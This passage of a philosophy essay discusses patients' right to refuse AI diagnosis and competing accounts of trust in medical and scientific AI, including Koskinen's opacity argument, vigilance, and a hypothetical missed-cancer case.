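The patient can also prevent a duty to defer from becoming a duty to act. In *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. (Søren Holm is not Sune Holm, who defends the Explanation View.) Bjerring and Busch mention this right to withdraw as something that might override the duty.

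Ploug and Holm give three grounds for it. First, physicians help patients form their own preferences and act on them, and a patient may not want a machine to interfere with this. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque. Third, a patient may reasonably worry about how the spread of AI in health care will affect society.

Only the concern about bias is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If a system performs worse for patients like this one, the clinician should trust it less, whether or not the patient objects. A patient can have the other concerns and still think the system is right. For example, she can refuse because she fears a future without human doctors, without claiming that her own doctor reads scans better.

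Refusing AI can increase a patient's risk of a wrong diagnosis. In the original example, the system was wrong about 7% of scans and the clinician about 14%, so choosing the clinician alone would double that risk. The patient may accept it, but the clinician should tell her about it first. She also has to know that the hospital plans to use AI. Berz thinks English law entitles patients to be told when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis. The AI Act's duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions covers only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, not medical devices as such.

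A right to refuse AI also means little unless the hospital can offer a competent diagnosis without it. If its doctors have stopped reading scans unaided, a patient who refuses AI may have no one competent to read theirs. Keeping a few doctors practised at reading scans unaided has drawbacks, so the hospital would have to decide how much the right is worth.

Patients don't have to involve themselves in the details, however. Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, compare a patient with someone who leaves a car at a garage in the morning and collects it in the evening. The mechanic would be wrong to refuse the owner an explanation, but the owner has no obligation to ask for one. Similarly, they think patients should be able to request an explanation or contest an AI-supported diagnosis, but may leave matters to their doctor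 if they prefer.

The timing of a patient's refusal affects what the clinician can reasonably believe. If the patient refuses before anyone runs the scan through the system, there is no output to believe, and the refusal is a good excuse for not consulting the system. If she refuses afterwards, the clinician already knows that the system returned "malignant" and can't reasonably go back to being as confident as before that the nodule is benign. The clinician can leave the output out of the treatment plan if the patient insists, but should tell her that there is now a reason to suspect cancer and offer a biopsy, which would show whether the nodule is malignant without using AI.

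## What "trust in AI" should refer to

A patient who leaves the details of her diagnosis to her doctor trusts that doctor. If the doctor relies on an AI system, it is less clear whom or what the patient is trusting. Public bodies often write as if people could trust the system itself. In 2019, for example, an expert group of the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Many philosophers think this phrase is a mistake because, in their view, people can rely on a machine but can't trust it.

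### Trust and reliance

The distinction between reliance and trust goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Nguyen illustrates it in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* with someone who walks past his door every day at five to twelve, which he comes to use as his signal to go and teach. If the person doesn't come one day, he may be disappointed, but he can't reasonably complain, because he only relied on the walk. If the person had promised to knock and didn't, he would feel betrayed, because he trusted the promise.

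According to Baier, we trust people when we count on their goodwill towards us. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley therefore replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust people to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to fulfil it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to depend on the leftovers, but he has no grounds to feel betrayed when there are none, because nobody had committed to providing them.

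Accuracy alone isn't enough for trust on either Baier's or Hawley's account. If an upgrade raises a diagnostic system's accuracy from 93% to 99%, the system becomes more reliable, but it doesn't acquire goodwill or make a commitment. Conversely, a devoted doctor can often be wrong. So if a clinician has an epistemic duty to adopt a system's diagnosis, that duty can't depend on trust in either sense. It has to depend on the system's reliability, just as a duty to accept a thermometer's reading would depend on the thermometer's reliability.

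### Relying on AI without trusting it

The simplest view is that people can rely on AI but should stop talking about trusting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that "machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". The best argument for this view is that trust makes sense only where betrayal is possible, and a diagnostic system can't betray anyone. Saying that a system "broke our trust" may also distract from the people who chose it and failed to test it.

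The interviews in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* seem to support this view. Eight obstetricians and five midwives in England discussed OxSys, a system then in development that uses data from 60,000 births to assess risks to the baby during labour. None had used it. They wanted quick, accurate assessments that took account of the individual patient, and evidence that the system improved outcomes. Most didn't mind whether a company or a university had built it "as long as it worked". They expected to remain responsible for decisions, and one obstetrician remarked that you couldn't go to court and say "the computer told me it's okay".

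The study concludes that the staff wanted to trust *that* the system's outputs were correct, without trusting *in* the system or its makers. This describes their attitude to the software well, but perhaps not to people. They wanted to know which patients the researchers had tested the system on and how large the errors were, and several wanted the research to have ethics approval. These are expectations about how people should behave. If a developer had hidden unfavourable results, the staff would surely have felt deceived and not just disappointed.

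Thirteen people's comments on an imaginary situation also can't show how clinicians will behave with a real system. According to the study, it is unclear whether staff will keep their sense of authority once such tools are in place, or how people who aren't AI experts could judge a system's accuracy for themselves, as these staff wanted to. Individual clinicians see too few cases to measure small differences in accuracy, so they have to depend on other people's honesty about the tests.

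Some philosophers do speak of trusting AI based on its record. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive grounds. Fan replies that opacity disqualifies such systems as objects of trust, and Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. This disagreement may be partly about words. If "trust" means well-founded reliance, the arguments for relying on tested systems support Baron. But they don't show that anyone can trust a system in Hawley's sense.

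### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen thinks there is a kind of trust that goes beyond reliance but doesn't have to be directed at a person. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will work. A climber trusts her rope when she puts its reliability out of her mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground at every step, but he doesn't trust it, because he tests each patch before putting his weight on it.

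Nguyen's best argument for his account is that it explains why people feel betrayed by things. Some people say they no longer trust the ground after an earthquake, and others feel betrayed by their failing memory. Nguyen suggests that when we stop questioning something, we make it part of how we think and act, so if it fails, we react much as we do when part of our own body fails. He doesn't claim that a rope that fails has done anything morally wrong, and he accepts that trust in people's goodwill or commitments is another form of trust.

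This kind of trust is useful because nobody has time to check everything. It also describes the attitude of a radiologist who has used an AI system for two years and no longer wonders whether its outputs are right, but it doesn't show that her attitude is justified. The system in the original example misreads seven scans out of a hundred, and no climber would trust a rope that failed at that rate.

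She might still be right not to question each output if she can't tell which ones are wrong. But an unquestioning user won't notice if the system gets worse. She has also made herself dependent on whoever controls it. The Prindle Institute's *A Different Way of Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen* raises this concern when discussing smartphone users' vulnerability to large corporations.

*Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) describes a still more basic kind of trust, which comes before the ability to form justified beliefs and extends to our senses and surroundings as well as to people. This is plausible for eyesight, since anyone who tests her eyes must use her senses to read the results. A clinician doesn't have to take a diagnostic system for granted, because she can compare its outputs with biopsies.

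### The people behind the system

When we cross a bridge, it seems natural to say we trust the engineers who designed it. Sanford Goldberg makes the same point about other designed objects. He thinks that if a phone fails, the owner's sense of betrayal is really directed at the manufacturer. On this view, "trust in AI" should refer to trust in the developers, testers, regulators and hospitals responsible for a system. They can make commitments, conceal test results, and answer for what they did.

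Nguyen replies that someone can trust an object's makers without trusting the object. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since she bought it, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, the developer of a diagnostic system may be honest and still not know that a hospital has changed its scanner. But somebody at the hospital does know, so Nguyen may have shown only that people other than the makers also need to be trustworthy.

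Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them. If she was right, a patient can rely on a hospital but can't trust it. One could reply that hospitals take on commitments by contract and in law, or that trust should be directed at the particular people who approve and monitor an AI system.

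### Koskinen's argument about science

Opacity creates a deeper problem for trusting the people behind a system, because they don't fully understand it either. Koskinen argues that this undermines the usual account of why scientists are justified in relying on one another. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so science needs trust between people who can take responsibility for their work.
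2. A scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if someone she can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
3. Nobody can fully understand how an essentially opaque AI system reaches its results.
4. So nobody can take full responsibility for the system, and scientists who depend on it have no suitable person to trust.

She calls the idea behind step 1 the *necessary trust view*. It comes from the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out that large research teams produce results that no member could vouch for alone, so members have to trust each other not to be careless or dishonest. Torsten Wilholt added that they also have to trust each other's value judgements, such as whether it is worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one. Scientists have some grounds for this trust, because they document their methods, review each other's papers and check each other's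 results, but they still have to trust the people who do the checking.

In step 3, a process is "essentially opaque" if the limits of the human mind prevent anyone from following it, even in principle. A microscope may be opaque to a biologist, but it isn't essentially opaque, because she can ask the person who designed it. Koskinen illustrates what can go wrong with opaque systems using a small, round, brightly coloured patch made by Tom Brown and his colleagues. If someone photographs a scene containing the patch, image classifiers label the photograph a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in it. It isn't entirely clear why this works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake.

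Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use AI systems. She objects that it concerns only reliability and leaves out the trust and responsibility that science also needs. She concludes that we currently have no satisfactory account of how AI fits into scientific cooperation, but not that scientists should stop using AI.

### AlphaFold2 and the opacity of people

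*Of Opaque Oracles* responds to Koskinen's argument with the example of AlphaFold2, the protein network. It argues that scientists need good evidence, from researchers they can trust, that the network is reliable, but that nobody has to understand everything it has learned. The paper therefore rejects step 2 of the argument but keeps much of the necessary trust view, because scientists still have to trust the people who ran the tests.

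Researchers have established about 300,000 protein structures by experiment, whereas AI has predicted more than 200 million. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists mostly don't test AlphaFold's predictions before using them in further work, such as drug discovery, where experiments come much later. This doesn't refute the reply, since a validated instrument would be of little use if every reading needed a separate test. But the evidence that AlphaFold is reliable has to cover the kinds of proteins scientists now use it for, and the researchers who did the original tests can't guarantee that it does.

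Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. This conflicts with the subtitle of *Of Opaque Oracles*, which says that such reliance poses "no novel problems". One could accept that reliance on deep learning needs a new justification and still agree with *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists can have one.

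Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes the link between understanding and responsibility. He notes that much AI in science isn't opaque. For opaque systems, he distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility". It could require fully understanding how the system works internally, as Koskinen assumes, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Developers can do the second with an opaque system.

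To show that full understanding is too much to ask, he gives the example of a three-year-old who damages someone's property. The parents are responsible even though they don't understand what is going on in the child's brain. This example doesn't quite fit the dispute, because Koskinen's question is when scientists may believe a result, and the parents' responsibility for the damage gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says.

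His comparison with researchers is stronger. Koskinen herself says that scientists' thought processes aren't fully transparent even to themselves. Peters argues that if we could trust only sources whose reasoning somebody fully understood, we couldn't trust any scientist. Scientific communities deal with this by checking researchers from the outside, through training, peer review and replication. He thinks developers and independent auditors can do something similar for AI.

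Koskinen had anticipated part of this. She says that a scientist has to give a public justification that others can examine, since scientists don't accept a conclusion merely because it emerged from someone's mind. The justification needn't describe the mental process that led to the conclusion. In a later reply to Peters, she argued that explanations of AI outputs don't provide such justifications. Her example was a researcher who uses AI to classify a large data set and can't explain the criteria for individual classifications.

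In *Living with Uncertainty*, his second paper on the subject, Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She supports her diagnosis by pointing to protein deposits in a certain brain region and describing her training and excellent record. He says an opaque system with suitable explanation tools could in principle provide the same kinds of support. Developers can test whether an explanation is accurate, for instance by masking the region it highlights and seeing whether the system's output changes.

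Colleagues can look at the deposits the neuroradiologist cites and judge whether they support her diagnosis, even if something else in the scan influenced her. They can do the same if an AI system highlights those deposits, but if it highlights an area where they see nothing unusual, they have only its track record to go on. Peters is therefore right that human and artificial opacity can be handled similarly, but only where the system's explanation gives people something to check. Otherwise they can rely on its track record, as *Of Opaque Oracles* recommends.

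Koskinen's concern about value judgements is harder to answer completely. Suppose two classifiers each misread 60 of 1,000 scans. One misses 50 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while the other misses 10 cancers and raises 50 false alarms. They are equally accurate, but most patients would prefer the second. Testers can discover this difference without looking inside either network, and someone can then take responsibility for choosing between them. But testers find only the patterns they look for, so they could miss that a classifier treats borderline cases differently depending on patients' weight. Nobody could take informed responsibility for that until someone had noticed it.

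They also disagree about blame. Peters worries that Koskinen's view lets developers escape responsibility by saying their system is opaque. She replied that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making a tool whose workings they can't vouch for. This seems right, since someone who sells a machine nobody understands can be at fault for selling it. Peters still thinks developers are *epistemically* responsible too, because they choose the training data and the tests. He suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so science that uses opaque AI might still deserve some trust, though somewhat less than science done entirely by people.

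### Trusting the clinician and the system together

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine think "trust in AI" should refer to the hybrid agent that a clinician and a system can form. The best argument for this is that a patient depends on what the two produce together. A good system doesn't help her if the clinician misreads its outputs, nor does a conscientious clinician if the system is bad. The pair also includes someone who can make commitments, unlike the system alone.

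The theories of such combined agents that Koskinen discusses make the proposal look less secure. Ronald Giere thought that the people and equipment around the Hubble telescope produce knowledge as one system, but that only the people are agents, because only they can take responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that a person and an instrument can form one agent if the person would respond when something went wrong, but with an opaque system she may not be able to tell that something has. Andy Clark drops this requirement, since we don't monitor our own memories either. But then the person can't stop and show her colleagues the whole process, as she could with an instrument that somebody understands.

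Giere's point also applies to the patient. If the clinician and the system are one agent, the clinician is still the only part of it that can care about the patient, keep a promise or apologise. The patient's trust in the pair is hard to distinguish from trust in the clinician to use a reliable system well.

### Vigilance

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") takes a position between "trust enthusiasts" and "trust sceptics". It agrees with Nguyen that people can have an unquestioning attitude towards AI, but argues that they should never trust blindly, however good a system is. They should stay *vigilant*, or disposed to suspend their unquestioning attitude when signs of a fault appear. Vigilance doesn't require constantly looking for faults, which would be incompatible with trust.

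The argument for vigilance is that any judgement that a source is trustworthy may be wrong. A vigilant user can work as fast as an unquestioning one most of the time and still react if a system labels a seagull as a toaster.

But the person using a system can't always tell when it has a fault. Suppose the share of cancers that a system misses rises from 5% to 15%, and one clinician uses it on 20 patients a year who have cancer. She should now expect three missed cancers a year instead of one. But even at the old rate, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year in thirteen, and she may not learn of any of them for months. A hospital network with 400 such patients a year would see about 60 missed cancers instead of 20 and could be almost certain that something had changed. Vigilance about an AI system therefore requires someone whose job is to count its errors, not just users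 who are ready to react.

### Is distrust a fear of being replaced?

The ethicist Andreas Wolkenstein suggests that many people distrust medical black boxes, even when they are accurate, because they are afraid of preemption, or having to give up their own reasons. Some philosophers connect preemption directly with trust. Keren, for example, thinks that trusting someone involves giving up precautions against their being wrong, and a person who still weighs her own reasons is keeping such a precaution.

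Wolkenstein thinks several things could encourage this fear. People keep hearing that algorithms are better than doctors. An opaque system returns a diagnosis rather than a measurement for a doctor to interpret, and nobody seems able to challenge it. Busy clinics may leave no time to challenge it anyway. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People distrust black boxes, and seem justified in doing so, because they assume that they must let the output replace all their other reasons.
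2. This assumption is false, because preemptionism is false.
3. So their distrust isn't justified.

The conclusion follows only if nothing but fear of preemption could justify distrust. But a patient may also distrust a system because she suspects that the developers tested it on people unlike her, that the company concealed bad results, or that nobody will be held responsible for a mistake. These doubts are just as strong if preemptionism is false. Lange's total evidence view even explains why it is reasonable to mistrust a system that doesn't meet the conditions for reliable use. Wolkenstein allows that people may want to understand the sources they depend on, and he doesn't claim to have evidence that fear of preemption is what motivates them.

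Refuting preemptionism may not remove the fear either. A patient who fears that her doctor will ignore her symptoms once the computer has returned "benign" is worried about what the doctor will do, not about which theory of authority is correct. If the hospital tells doctors to enter the system's verdict every time, she has good reason to worry. Even on the total evidence view, her reasons will add nothing if a very good system has already used all her evidence, and she may find that just as unwelcome.

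The argument applies to someone who rejects an accurate system only because she thinks using it would mean giving up her own judgement. She is mistaken, because she may weigh its output with everything else she knows. Wolkenstein recommends "healthy mistrust" rather than complete trust, since the objections to preemptionism are also reasons to keep some precautions. He wants more precautions when more is at stake, and adds that the safeguard could be a second algorithm that watches for errors in the first, rather than a human being.

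### A missed cancer

The differences between these views matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a clinician suspects that a patient, Elena, has lung cancer. The system returns "benign", the clinician accepts this, and nobody orders a biopsy. A year later the cancer has spread. It turns out that the hospital had replaced its scanner shortly before Elena's visit. The developer had instructed hospitals to retest the system after such a change, and the hospital had agreed but hadn't done it. By the time of Elena's scan, the system had already missed three other patients' cancers.

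| View of trust | Who or what let someone down | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| People can only rely on AI | The system failed, but only people can have wronged Elena | The hospital stops relying on the system until it has new test results |
| Trust is an unquestioning attitude | The system let down the clinician, who had stopped questioning it | The clinician goes back to checking its outputs |
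| Trust belongs to the people behind the system | The hospital, which broke its commitment to retest | The hospital makes a named person responsible for retesting |
| Trust belongs to the hybrid agent | The clinician and the system as a pair | The hospital changes how clinicians learn and work with the system |
| Vigilance matters more than trust | Anyone who should have noticed the earlier missed cancers | The hospital counts errors and suspends the system if they rise |

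Elena may never have heard of the system, in which case she could not have had an unquestioning attitude towards it. Nguyen's account explains why the clinician feels betrayed, but Elena's complaint is against people. Treating the clinician and the system as a pair also risks blaming the wrong person. Of the two, only the clinician can answer for the mistake, but she may have had no way of knowing that the new scanner affected the outputs.

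If people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, Elena's complaint must be against people. That is correct, but it doesn't identify which people. The hospital made a commitment and broke it, so on Hawley's account of trust her complaint is mainly against the hospital, if a hospital is the kind of thing that can be trusted, or against whoever was in charge of retesting. Keeping a count of the system's errors might have prevented the harm even if everyone had forgotten about the scanner. A hospital that tells patients they can trust its AI should therefore be able to tell them how often the system is right for people like them and who has committed to checking it regularly.

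Suppose instead that the hospital had retested the system properly and knew that it missed 5 of every 100 cancers, while its clinicians missed 10 without it. Elena's cancer was one that the system missed. She has been harmed just as badly, but perhaps nobody has betrayed her, because the hospital promised to diagnose her carefully and couldn't have promised always to be right. It still owes her an honest account of what happened. If it stopped using the system because of her case, it would probably miss more cancers.
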